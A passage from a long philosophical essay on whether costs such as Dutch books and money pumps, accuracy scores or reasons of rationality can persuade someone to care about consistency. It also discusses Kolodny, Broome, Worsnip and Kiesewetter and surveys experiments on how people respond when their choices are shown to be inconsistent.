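Every step down the table helps him, even if he stops halfway. Most of the improvement in accuracy comes early, while the sure loss shrinks at a steady rate.

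But not every way of becoming coherent is sure to make him more accurate. If he became 0.3 confident of rain and 0.7 confident of no rain, he would be coherent and safe from the bookmaker. If it then rained, his squared error would be 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, compared with 0.52 if he had left his credences alone.

Konek objects that reducing exposure to Dutch books does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose Joshua has to choose between two options. The first pays 3 if his coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. The second costs him 1 if it lands heads and pays 6 if it lands tails. Given the coin's true chances, the first is worth 3.8 on average and the second 4.6. If Joshua relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he correctly chooses the second. If he moves both credences towards 0.5 to protect himself from bookmakers, his credence in heads will eventually pass one third, and he will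 switch to the worse option.

Konek still thinks that Staffel's general approach can succeed. He proposes measuring the practical value of credences by how well they guide choices. He argues that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of moving towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and practical value. A persuader can therefore tell an inconsistent person that some partial repairs are worth making, though not that every repair is an improvement.

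### What a person must have to be moved by a cost

Suppose the man with the tickets understands this argument. He doesn't want to lose 20p, and he sees that he will if he keeps betting on his present credences. He still has to act on this, and doing what his aims require is itself a kind of coherence. So a critic can complain that arguments from cost are circular, since they persuade people to care about coherence only if they are already coherent.

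The critic is right about what these arguments assume. Gustafsson directs his money pumps at "otherwise rational agents" and lists the requirements he takes for granted. The main one is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. If the coffee drinker rejects this, she can agree that she paid a penny for nothing and see no problem with that. The argument from accuracy needs a similar assumption, that a person shouldn't keep her credences when she can see that other credences are certain to be more accurate.

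The Dutch book argument assumes even more. Brian Hedden has pointed out that the usual way of calculating a fair price takes a person's confidence in no rain to be 1 minus his confidence in rain. If the man pays 60p for the rain ticket, he stands to gain 40p or lose 60p. The usual calculation is 0.6 × 40p − 0.4 × 60p = 0, so the price is fair. But his confidence in no rain is also 0.6, and with that figure he gets 0.6 × 40p − 0.6 × 60p = −12p, which makes the ticket look like a bad buy. He would then pay no more than 50p for either ticket, and two tickets at 50p cost exactly the £1 they are certain to pay. So the argument must assume that he already follows some of the laws of probability when he sets his prices. If he does buy both tickets at 60p, however, he will lose 20p no matter how he arrived at the price.

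Whether this circularity matters depends on how far the agent's indifference extends. The argument may still persuade someone who is indifferent to only some kinds of incoherence, just as most people who can't read music can use a written guide to it because they can read words. The charge of circularity succeeds if the agent is indifferent to *every* kind. He would agree that he was going to lose 20p, want to keep it, and go ahead anyway. Raising the loss to £20 or £2,000 would not help, because he would still not connect what he wants with what he does.

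The tenant is only partly indifferent to consistency. He doesn't mind having contradictory beliefs, but he does act on his aims, as he did when he looked up the right time for his train. An argument from cost can therefore persuade him to make his beliefs about the landlord agree with each other. He can accept this argument only if he already fits means to ends. That doesn't make it circular, because its conclusion is that he should make his beliefs agree, not that he should start fitting means to ends.

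These arguments have limits even when the agent is only partly indifferent. Some people respond to a loss today but ignore a much bigger one next year, so a persuader has to find a kind of loss that her listener acts on. And a person who chooses means to suit his ends will look for the easiest means. If he can avoid the loss by staying away from bookmakers, he has no reason yet to change his credences. The argument gets him to repair a conflict only where working around it would be harder, as with the nurse who doesn't know whether her patient has had his dose.

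### Does inconsistency protect against manipulation?

The agent could also reply that his inconsistency is useful. In the 2009 thread, another participant inferred from the commenter's claim about guesswork that people who don't want to be easily manipulated should "be irrational and inconsistent", and asked whether this was right.

The inference is bad, although the participant presented it as the contrapositive of the commenter's claim. Someone who is very hard to persuade to care about consistency might still be easily talked into other things, such as buying a timeshare. One reply said that a person who tried to be inconsistent on purpose would follow the well-known cognitive biases, and so would be predictably irrational and "unusually easy to manipulate".

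Somebody then asked how manipulable determinedly irrational people are in practice. One participant answered "extremely", but added that when people are already acting against their own interests, exploiting what they are doing can be more convenient than influencing them. Another said it depended on the goal and on how well he or she understood "the framework of their irrationality", and found some highly manipulable and others not at all. Both answers are reports of personal experience, and nobody in the thread offered better evidence.

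The money pump helps explain why they disagreed. The coffee drinker's preferences are inconsistent but completely stable, so the café owner only has to learn three facts about her to predict her response to every offer. If she tossed a coin each time instead, he could not rely on her to complete the circle. Being unpredictable, which is different from being inconsistent, would protect her, but she would also turn down half of the good offers she received and accept half of the bad ones. One participant made a similar point, saying that inconsistency makes a person harder to anticipate but "carries some very high costs", and recommended keeping one's motives secret. Secrecy would work just as well against the café owner and do the coffee drinker much less harm.

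Ramsey's remark about the form of the options supports the same conclusion. If a person's choice depends on how it is worded, whoever words it has some control over her. Someone selling tickets to the man with the credences of 0.6 would offer them one at a time, while someone buying them from him would offer to take the pair.

However, manipulators can also exploit people who *do* care about consistency. A salesman may ask a father whether he wants the best for his children and, when he says yes, offer him an encyclopaedia. The father feels that refusing to buy it would contradict his answer. Someone indifferent to consistency could say yes to the question and still refuse the encyclopaedia without discomfort. A careful thinker could do the same by noticing that the two answers don't conflict, but most people don't think that carefully when dealing with a salesman.

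Inconsistency probably protects people from manipulators who rely on a wish to be consistent, but exposes them to manipulators who can spot a pattern in their choices. People who are inconsistent in familiar ways seem most at risk, because many others already know the pattern.

### Granting the cost and leaving it

In another thread on the same forum, a commenter said they valued breadth of perspective and flexibility of viewpoint more than internal consistency, and quoted Walt Whitman's lines about containing multitudes. Someone replied that, for an agent able to choose its own values, not valuing consistency would be like not valuing logic, and would leave the agent open to Dutch books and blackmail. The commenter agreed about the Dutch books and called this "a failing", but said that fixing it was "not high on my list of self-improvements". The commenter added that looking inconsistent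 might also make a person seem unreliable, but did not consider this much of a problem because all their perspectives could agree on seeming reliable.

The argument did persuade the commenter, who accepted that the loss was real and counted it as a reason to change, though a small one compared with the others. Someone who loses 20p to a bookmaker twice a year, and would need several weekends to put her credences in order, is sensible to leave them as they are. Thorstad's car buyer could say the same. If the reason to be consistent is that inconsistency leads to a loss, it is only as strong as the loss is large, and people who weigh it properly will often conclude that their time is better spent on other things.

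The commenter also said that flexibility would matter less as a skill if technology made it easy to alter one's values, much as calculators made it less valuable to do logarithms in one's head. This suggests that the ranking rested partly on practical grounds and that new facts could change it. Arguments about consistency could therefore persuade the commenter, whether or not they did in that thread.

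When arguments from cost succeed, they persuade someone to care about consistency as a means, as the shopkeeper cares about her accounts. Such a person has no reason to stay consistent when inconsistency would benefit them. Suppose the man who was 0.6 confident of rain and 0.6 confident of no rain corrects his credences to avoid losing 20p. He then meets a stranger who buys both tickets every morning at 60p each, but only from people who really have credences of 0.6 and 0.6. If the man cares about consistency only for the money, he should try to get his old credences back.

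## The case that consistency gives no reason of its own

If the man with the two tickets should go back to his old credences whenever a stranger will pay him to, the arguments from cost have not given him a reason to be consistent as such, and perhaps there isn't one. In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), the philosopher Niko Kolodny looked for a normative reason to have coherent attitudes, whatever they are about, and found none. John Broome asked that year whether there is such a reason and could not answer.

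If no such reason exists, one of the tenant's two beliefs about his landlord is still false. But he makes no further mistake by not minding that they conflict, and a persuader who told him he ought to mind would be wrong.

A guest can agree that etiquette requires her to wait for her host before eating, and still ask whether she has any reason to do what etiquette requires. Kolodny similarly accepts that people can be irrational, but asks whether they have any reason to do what rationality requires. Way (2009), in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, explains why it would be surprising if they had no such reason. Calling someone irrational seems to be a serious criticism in itself, unlike calling their table manners incorrect.

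### Ava's terrible belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. Suppose that she doesn't intend to do it. Most philosophers think it incoherent to believe that one ought to do something and not intend to do it, but they disagree about how to state the requirement that Ava breaks:

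- **Narrow scope:** If Ava believes that she ought to do it, then rationality requires her to intend to do it.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if Ava believes that she ought to do it, she intends to do it.

"Scope" means how much of the sentence "requires" applies to. If B stands for Ava's belief, I for the intention and R for "rationality requires", the narrow version is B → R(I) and the wide version is R(B → I).

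Ava has the belief, so the narrow version implies by modus ponens that rationality requires her to intend to extinguish all human life. If there is always a reason to do what rationality requires, she has a reason to intend it, and she gave herself that reason by adopting a crazy belief. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

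Beliefs raise the same problem. The tenant believes that his landlord is honest and that an honest landlord would not have cheated him. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to believe that the landlord did not cheat him. If that requirement gave him a reason, he could get a reason to believe something just by believing other things without evidence. Broome pointed out that the problem is even worse, because every statement follows from itself, so every belief would give him a reason to hold it.

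### The wide-scope cure

The wide version avoids this result, because R(B → I) and B do not together imply R(I). Ava can satisfy the requirement equally well by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. Similarly, someone going to a party can plan at noon to obey the rule against drinking and driving by staying sober or by leaving the car at home.

Broome and others therefore propose the wide reading to avoid bootstrapping. On this reading, there can always be a reason to be coherent without Ava having a reason to kill anyone. It also fits how charges of inconsistency work, since Ravi learned only that he had to give up at least one of his views on tax.

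Kolodny thinks the wide reading misdescribes rationality. Suppose a man believes he ought to visit his mother in hospital, can't be bothered, and so stops believing that he ought to. He now satisfies the wide requirement, but he seems less rational than someone who starts from the same belief and decides to go. Kolodny thinks requirements should reflect the direction in which a rational person would reason, so he prefers the narrow reading. If rationality supplied reasons, that reading would lead to bootstrapping, so he concludes that rationality doesn't supply any.

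Defenders of the wide reading answer that a separate rule forbids people to base a belief about what they ought to do on their lack of an intention to do it. This handles the case of the man and his mother, but it means that the wide requirement is not the only requirement of rationality.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 2005 that the cure fails even if the wide reading is correct:

1. Suppose that Ava has a reason to satisfy the wide requirement.
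2. Anyone with a reason to do something has some reason to take any step that would help bring it about.
3. Intending to extinguish all human life would bring it about that Ava satisfies the requirement.
4. So she has some reason to intend to extinguish all human life.

Several philosophers reject step 2, at least as a rule without exceptions. A man has a reason to keep his flat warm, and setting fire to it would warm it, but it sounds wrong to say he has any reason to set fire to it. Someone who accepts step 2 will say he does have a reason, but much stronger reasons outweigh it. But then a defender of the wide reading could say the same about Ava's reason, and the conclusion would be odd but not monstrous.

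Kieran Setiya's 2007 version of the argument needs only a weaker principle, that a reason to do something is also a reason to do whatever is *necessary* for it. Suppose that Ava cannot give up her belief. She can then satisfy the requirement only by forming the intention, so she has a reason to form it. The guest at the party is in a similar position. He has already been drinking, so he can comply with the rule only by leaving the car, and everyone agrees that he has a reason to do that.

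Broome also rejects this weaker principle, while Benjamin Kiesewetter defends it. Michael Bratman, who thinks that people have reason to be coherent because incoherent people do not govern themselves, replies that this reason no longer applies when someone is psychologically unable to change the attitude. That is plausible for Ava, who hardly governs herself if she cannot change a belief like that. But critics have challenged Bratman's reply, and both arguments against the wide reading depend on disputed principles about means and ends, so they do not show that the cure fails.

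### Looking for the reason

Even if a requirement has no terrible consequences, there must be some reason to obey it. Korsgaard holds that coherence is necessary for being an agent. Other philosophers have proposed that it is necessary for governing oneself, or for other people to be able to interpret us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such proposals face at least one of two objections. Coherence may not always contribute to the good in question, and people may not always have a reason to want that good. A man with two incompatible opinions about Richard III can still govern himself well, and a hermit may have no reason to care whether anyone can interpret him. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, who wrote the entry, conclude that nobody has shown that any existing proposal avoids both objections. They disagree with each other about whether coherence gives people reasons, so this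 conclusion is not just one side's opinion of the other.

For beliefs, the obvious candidate is truth. Kolodny's answer is that a set of beliefs can be perfectly consistent and entirely false, so a person who makes her beliefs consistent may not get any closer to the truth. A simple way of scoring beliefs shows what is right about this and what it leaves out. Give the tenant one point for a true belief, take away two for a false one, and give him nothing for having no opinion:

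| What he believes | If the landlord is honest | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and not honest | −1 | −1 |
| Only honest | +1 | −2 |
| Only not honest | −2 | +1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the landlord is like, the tenant would do better to have no opinion than to hold both beliefs. (This assumes that a false belief lowers the score by more than a true one raises it. Otherwise, believing both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails would score no worse than having no opinion.) So there seems to be a reason against contradicting oneself. But if the tenant becomes consistent by keeping the false belief, his score in the table falls from −1 to −2. He therefore has a reason to avoid one inconsistent state, but not a reason to favour every consistent one. Kolodny could say that the reason comes from the value of truth and that consistency adds nothing to it.

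He also asks what use a reason to be coherent would be to someone making up her mind. When the tenant considers whether his landlord is honest, he thinks about the missing deposit and the friend who recommended the flat. He might also think about his other beliefs, but only their truth matters to the question. If the landlord kept £400 without cause, that fact counts against his honesty, but the tenant's belief that he kept it does not. A reason to adopt a belief because it would match other beliefs resembles an offer of £50 to adopt it. The offer might make the belief worth having, but it has no bearing on whether the landlord is honest, and many philosophers deny that such offers are reasons for belief.

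Nicholas Southwood, in "Vindicating the Normativity of Rationality" (2008), rejects the demand for a further justification. He compares it with the question "Why be moral?", which the philosopher H. A. Prichard dismissed in 1912. Prichard thought that anyone who justifies keeping a promise by its benefits has missed the point, because having promised is already the reason. Southwood thinks that there are likewise "reasons of rationality", and that if a combination of attitudes is irrational, that is itself a reason not to have it.

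Kolodny objects that it would be fetishistic to aim at coherence for its own sake. John Brunero objects that Prichard relied on moral duties being self-evident, and the reason to be coherent is not. Brunero's objection is a particular problem for anyone trying to persuade the tenant. Hardly anyone needs convincing that there is a reason to keep promises, but the tenant has thought about his two beliefs and cannot see why the conflict should matter. Southwood may be right that the tenant is overlooking a reason, but Southwood can only tell him that the combination is irrational, and the tenant might well concede that without being persuaded.

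Broome is more cautious. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he says that he believes rationality is normative but has no satisfactory argument for it. That belief is reasonable if rationality seems normative to you strongly enough, since failing to find a reason doesn't prove that none exists. But it can't be used to persuade the tenant, to whom rationality doesn't seem normative.

### Where the pressure comes from

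Most people feel they must do something when they notice a contradiction in what they think. If there is no reason to be coherent, Kolodny has to explain this feeling, and he does so with what he calls the transparency account. On this account, as Way sets it out, rationality has only one basic requirement. If you believe you have conclusive reason for an attitude or an act, rationality requires it of you. For rationality to require it is simply for you to have that belief.

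Suppose the tenant decides that his tenancy agreement proves the landlord cheated him, and feels he has to believe he was cheated. According to Kolodny, the pressure he feels comes from the agreement, or from what he takes it to prove, and not from a separate demand for coherence. An observer can say that rationality requires the tenant to believe he was cheated, but the observer is then saying only that the tenant thinks he has a conclusive reason to believe it. The name "transparency" fits because a person who tries to look at the demands of rationality sees through them to the reasons he thinks he has.

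Southwood complains that this explains away the authority of rationality, and Kolodny would agree, because he thinks rationality only appears to be normative. Way illustrates the point with someone who thinks nothing is ever really a reason for anything. On Kolodny's account, this person could accept every requirement of rationality, since he doesn't deny that people *believe* they have reasons.

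Jason Bridges, in *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality*, argues that Kolodny's account fails to explain even why rationality appears normative. The explanation works only from the point of view of the person whose attitudes are in question. When a friend tells the tenant that he is being irrational, she seems to be criticising him, and she can think the criticism serious without believing that any of his supposed reasons are good. If she were only describing what he believes about his reasons, it would be hard to see why it sounds like a criticism to her. Kolodny could reply that she is imagining herself in the tenant's place, but people also find irrationality objectionable in those they have no sympathy for. Bridges then sketches an alternative on which rationality has a genuine normative role.

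The tenant's case is another difficulty for the transparency account. He may believe both that his landlord is honest and that his landlord is not, without having any view about his reasons for either belief. Then no belief about reasons conflicts with anything else he believes, so on the transparency account he is not irrational. Someone who thinks indifference to consistency is harmless may accept this, but most people would say his thinking has gone wrong before he forms any opinion about his reasons.

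Way prefers a similar account, which Derek Parfit and Mark Schroeder have defended. In its simple form, it says that rationality requires you to do what you would have conclusive reason to do if your beliefs were true. Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin may therefore rationally take a sip, because he would have a reason to drink it if it were gin. Way points out that this account explains rationality by facts about what would be a reason for what, which anyone who thinks that nothing is ever a reason would have to deny. He concludes that rationality can be normative even though people sometimes have no reason to do what it requires. Kiesewetter has answered that this makes rationality normative only in a technical sense, because the man still has no reason to drink the petrol.

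The simple form is also hard to apply to the tenant. It depends on what he would have reason to do if his beliefs about the landlord were all true, and they could not all be true. Way presents the simple form only as a first attempt, and a fuller version would have to specify which of the tenant's beliefs to set aside.

### What a conflict gives away

Kiesewetter argues in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017) that being rational consists in responding correctly to the reasons one's evidence makes available, and that coherence is not a further requirement. On his view, incoherence matters because it guarantees that a person has responded incorrectly to some of those reasons. Evidence can never sufficiently support both "he is honest" and "he is not honest", so anyone who believes both has at least one belief without sufficient support. Kolodny suggested related ideas in papers after 2005.

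If a bookkeeper's two columns disagree, at least one entry is wrong, though the totals do not show which. Wanting the entries to be right is enough reason for her to look for the error, even if she doesn't care about agreement between the columns for its own sake.

So even if the tenant does not value consistency, the persuader can tell him, "You have misjudged your evidence about this man somewhere." If he cares whether his evidence supports his beliefs, he has a reason to look again. If he cares about that only when money is involved, she must return to the arguments from cost.

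Kiesewetter's view also sensibly implies that the author who expects a mistake in her own book needn't be irrational. Her evidence supports each of her beliefs, so their inconsistency does not show that she has misjudged anything.

### Worsnip's reason about deliberation

Worsnip thinks that coherence matters in its own right and that Kiesewetter cannot reduce it to responding to reasons. In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), he tries to meet Kolodny's objection that a reason to be coherent would be useless in deliberation. He agrees that incoherence is not evidence for or against any particular belief, but he takes it to be a reason to structure deliberation by treating the incoherent combination as off limits and choosing among the rest. When the tenant asks himself whether his landlord is honest, he should consider "honest", "not honest" and "I don't know", but not "both".

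This is a good description of how people normally deliberate. Somebody planning a Saturday doesn't consider being in two towns at noon. But it raises Kolodny's question again, because the tenant can ask what reason he has to leave "both" off the list. If the answer is that "both" could not be true, the reason seems to come from truth rather than coherence. If it is only that the combination is incoherent, the tenant will want to know why that should restrict his thinking. A 2022 article by Daoust and a 2023 review of the book by Kiesewetter criticise Worsnip's defence of reasons to be coherent.

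Worsnip defines a combination of attitudes as incoherent if anyone who sees it clearly is disposed to give up part of it. Some sceptics, including Wooram Lee in 2022, object that some of these combinations are impossible to sustain, not merely hard. They argue that a supposed requirement nobody can break isn't a requirement, just as no rule could forbid people to be in two places at once. Worsnip can partly answer this objection, because his definition requires only a disposition, and because people can have incoherent attitudes when they aren't thinking about all of them together.

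A harder case for Worsnip is a smoker who thinks with complete clarity that she ought to quit but does not intend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if she really has no disposition to change either attitude, his definition forces him to say either that she doesn't exist as described or that she isn't incoherent. Both answers are hard to accept, because such smokers seem to exist and most philosophers call them irrational. The tenant is in the same position if he sincerely agrees that he ought to settle the question about his landlord but does not intend to.

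### Arguing about one belief at a time

On Kolodny's view, a persuader who wants the tenant to have consistent beliefs doesn't need to appeal to consistency. She asks why he thinks the landlord is honest, and he says that a friend recommended the man three years ago. She asks why he thinks the landlord cheated him, and he shows her an invoice for £200 of cleaning that he didn't owe under the tenancy agreement, along with an email in which the landlord admits knowing this. She points out that the friend had never asked for a deposit back. He decides that the recommendation is weak evidence and the email is conclusive, so he stops believing that the landlord is honest.

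He has been rationally persuaded in the full sense, and his beliefs about the landlord are now consistent, although he never had to want them to be. He did have to see that the email counts against the landlord's honesty, which takes an ordinary inference, and to give up a belief once he thought the evidence was against it. Most people who don't care about contradictions can do both on some subjects.

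It does not make him care about consistency, though, and next month he may contradict himself about his employer. The 2009 commenter talked about arguing people into *caring*. Kolodny would grant that no sound argument can show that consistency matters for its own sake, but he would deny that pushing motivational buttons is the only option left. For many purposes it is enough that the tenant now has the right belief about the landlord, and the persuader would have to look at the evidence anyway to know which belief was right.

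The method fails with a tenant who agrees that the email proves the landlord dishonest but still believes the landlord is honest. Kolodny would call the tenant irrational for not believing what he thinks he has conclusive reason to believe, but the persuader can only point to the email again.

### Two attitudes with nothing wrong with them

Arguing about each belief separately works when one of them is a mistake. It is less clear what to do when neither is.

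Suppose the evidence about the landlord is mixed, and one sensible person could conclude from it that he is honest while another concluded that he isn't. Some philosophers think that evidence can be permissive in this way. If they are right, a reasonable person could hold either of the tenant's two beliefs, and the persuader could go through the evidence for each without finding a fault. The tenant's only mistake would be holding both at once. Philosophers who reject permissiveness, as Kiesewetter's view seems to require here, would say that the tenant should have no opinion when the evidence is mixed. The persuader could then tell him that he doesn't have enough evidence for either belief, which is probably true in most cases like this one.

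If the evidence really is permissive, she can still remind him that one of his two beliefs must be false, and that dropping either would remove the certainty of holding a false belief. By the scores given earlier, only dropping both guarantees that he does better, since if he drops just one he may keep the false one. But that argument requires him to care about error.

Plans provide clearer cases, because people are so often free to do a thing or not. The shopper who will not get on her bike plans to go to the supermarket, and nothing is wrong with going. She correctly believes that she needs the bike to get there. And since she doesn't have to go shopping, she doesn't have to get on her bike. A persuader who examined these attitudes one by one would approve of them all, even though the shopper is doing nothing to carry out her plan.

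Kolodny has suggested that settling on an end can change one's reasons, so that once the shopper has decided to go, getting on the bike is no longer optional. This sounds like bootstrapping again, though on a smaller scale, since she was free to choose the end. Kiesewetter says instead that an intention one will not carry out tends to waste effort. The shopper may write a list, turn down a neighbour's offer to fetch her some milk, and spend the morning wondering when to leave. She therefore has a reason to decide between getting on the bike and giving up the trip. He accepts that this reason is not always present. If she writes no list, turns down no offer and gives the trip no further thought, her intention seems to do her no harm.

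Philosophers who believe in reasons of coherence can say that she ought to make up her mind even then. Their view has the advantage of explaining why her state looks irrational whether or not it wastes anything. But if she is indifferent to coherence, that explanation doesn't help to persuade her.

Incoherent credences can do very little harm. The person in the earlier example is 0.61 confident of rain and 0.4 confident of no rain, and the evidence permits each number. Some philosophers avoid the problem by saying that evidence like this supports a range instead of an exact figure. If the exact figures are permissible, reviewing the weather evidence will not correct them. Lowering each by 0.005 would make them coherent, but it would reduce her squared error by only 0.00005, from 0.3121 to 0.31205 if it rained and from 0.7321 to 0.73205 if it didn't. A bookmaker could take a penny from her.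 If nothing else can be said against her credences, ignoring the conflict seems sensible. Anyone who says she still has a reason to repair it must believe in a reason that does not depend on accuracy, money or evidence, and Kolodny's challenge is to say what that reason is.

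## What people do when shown that they are inconsistent

Philosophers disagree about whether a harmless inconsistency gives anyone a reason to fix it, but experimenters can measure how often people fix one when someone points it out. In most of these experiments, participants choose between gambles in a way that breaks a rule of consistent choice. The experimenter then shows them the inconsistency, or gives them an argument for the rule, and lets them choose again.

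Someone who sticks to her choices after being shown that they conflict with a rule of consistency may not mind the conflict, or she may think the rule is mistaken, in which case she has nothing to fix by her own standards. The best-known early experiment concerned a rule that some very capable people reject.

### Allais's two choices

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais gave the American statistician Leonard Savage a pair of choices. In the version Allais published the next year, with prizes in francs, they were:

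- **First choice:** (A) 100 million for certain, or (B) a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- **Second choice:** (C) an 11% chance of 100 million and otherwise nothing, or (D) a 10% chance of 500 million and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D, and Savage made the same kind of choices. This breaks the *sure-thing principle* of his own theory, which tells people to ignore any event in which their options have the same result. The conflict is easier to see if the gambles are lotteries with 100 tickets (prizes in millions):

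| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Savage thought it over, reversed his preference between C and D, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

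Allais thought choosing A and D was reasonable. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, whereas someone who takes D expects to win nothing anyway. On this view the last column matters because it makes A certain.

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives choices that tempted them to break five principles of decision theory. The executives read arguments for and against the principles, discussed them with him for about half an hour, and could then revise their choices. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most choices fitted the principles either at the start or after the discussion. But the executives could probably guess which answers MacCrimmon preferred, and later experimenters worried that he had influenced them unintentionally.

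In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of discussion. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money. Those who broke the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for it, and those who followed it read Allais's argument against it. Few people changed their choices, and breaking the principle remained the most common response. In a second experiment, participants read both arguments before choosing. Most then followed the principle in Allais's problem, but they rated the argument against it as more convincing.

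Two economists at the University of Osnabrück recently repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real money. Sixty of them broke the principle before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards. The totals hide a lot of movement:

- Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument.
- Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument, nearly all of them in the way he recommends.

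Half of the 32 people whom Savage's argument persuaded had started with the opposite pattern, B and C, which nobody seems to have an argument for. By the end, 50 of the 61 people who broke the principle were choosing as Allais would. Many of these people therefore responded to an argument about how their choices should fit together, but such an argument could move them away from Savage's rule as well as towards it. The people who kept choosing A and D may simply agree with Allais.

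### The man who kept his bids

Other inconsistencies are harder to defend. Suppose one bet gives an 80% chance of £5 and another gives a 10% chance of £40. Each pays £4 on average. Someone might choose the first bet when offered both, yet put a higher price on the second when asked to value them separately.

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* reports three experiments by Slovic and Lichtenstein. Participants chose between a bet with a better chance of winning and a bet with a larger prize, and later named a price for each. People who had chosen the safer bet often set a higher price on the other one. The psychologists' explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and do not lower it enough to allow for the odds.

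Lichtenstein and Slovic also published an interview with a man who had done this. He had bid 550 points for one bet and 400 for another, but preferred the second. He agreed that this was strange, said it didn't bother him, and doubted that the experimenter could persuade him it was irrational. The experimenter then walked him through a money pump. He would buy the first bet for 550 points, swap it for the second, and sell that one back for 401, which left him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He accepted every step and asked how many times they would go through it, but he did not change his bids, and the experimenter eventually gave up.

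He is probably the closest match to the indifferent agent in any of these experiments. He could follow the reasoning and agreed that something was wrong, but he did nothing to correct it. However, the trades seem to have been hypothetical, and he might have objected to a real loss.

Economists have tried it with real losses. In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien reported that trades like these narrowed the gap between people's prices, although reversals stayed about as frequent. In 1990 Ruey-Ling Chu and Yun-Peng Chu found that most reversals disappeared after a few rounds of losing money. These participants may not have come to care about consistency, since they could have learned to bid less for long shots just as the stallholder learns to buy fewer umbrellas.

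### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

To distinguish people who reject a rule from people who accept it but fail to follow it, an experimenter has to ask them about the rule first. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

Each participant first saw a series of rules, with coloured circles standing for gambles she had not yet seen. For each rule, she decided whether to have it determine her choice or to choose for herself, and that decision could affect how much money she took home. She then made 33 choices between gambles, many from earlier experiments in which people had broken these rules. Finally, the computer showed her every case in which her choices conflicted with a rule she had selected. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do nothing.

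Between 82% and 90% of participants selected each of the six standard rules. This did not make them any better at following the rules. People who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Altogether there were 468 conflicts between a rule and the choices of someone who had selected it:

| Rule, in rough terms | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
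|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't let a third option change which of two you prefer | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Don't choose in a circle | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't change your choice because a part the gambles share has changed | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Don't change your choice because both gambles gain the same extra part | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
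| Take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| **All six** | **468** | **47%** | **13%** | **37%** |

In the few remaining cases, people changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed the choices and dropped the rule as well.

The last rule in the table was the most popular of the six, but people changed their choices to fit it least often. It is hard to imagine a good argument for taking a gamble with worse chances at every level of prize, so the people who left those conflicts alone probably didn't object to the rule. Many may not have understood how their choices broke it. The three rules at the bottom of the table all involve combining gambles, which makes the conflicts hard to see.

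Tiredness may also have contributed. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone the first time a given rule came up and 40% the last time, though that difference could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, people selected more rules and so had more conflicts. The share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%, too large a rise to be chance. People seem to have cared enough to repair a few conflicts but not many.

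Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes that people corrected once they had more information. A follow-up with 500 people online makes this interpretation less certain. It tested only the rule about adding the same part to both gambles, and included puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did worse than average on the puzzles were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the rule (36%) as to drop the rule (17%). People who did better than average were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). Those who changed their choices also made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule.

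The people who quickly revised their choices may have had strong opinions about the rule, or they may have been unsure of their choices and glad of help. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that all of them ended up following it.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also offered participants the *opposite* of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". The reanalysis tested whether people changed their choices to fit a standard rule more often than to fit its opposite. It found clear evidence of this for only two rules, the one about third options and the one about circles.

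They conclude that people do not see breaches of the other four rules as mistakes, which goes too far. People changed their choices to fit the rule "choose the same way when the same pair comes up again" in 79% of conflicts with it, the highest figure for any rule. Hardly anyone selected the opposite of this rule, so there were only seven conflicts with the opposite rule to compare, too few to tell us much about why people changed their choices.

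Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on the third-option rule with 451 people online. This time 78% selected the rule, and 51% selected its opposite. People who had selected the rule and broken it changed an average of 21% of the offending choices to fit, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect was in the same direction as in the original but much smaller. Many of these people must have selected both a rule and its opposite, so some of them can't have been paying much attention.

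### The same investment described twice

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement. They never stated a rule, but described the same investments in several ways. One description might show two stages, each with a 50% chance of going well, while another gave only the resulting 25% chances. A student who preferred the riskier investment in one description and the safer one in the other was inconsistent.

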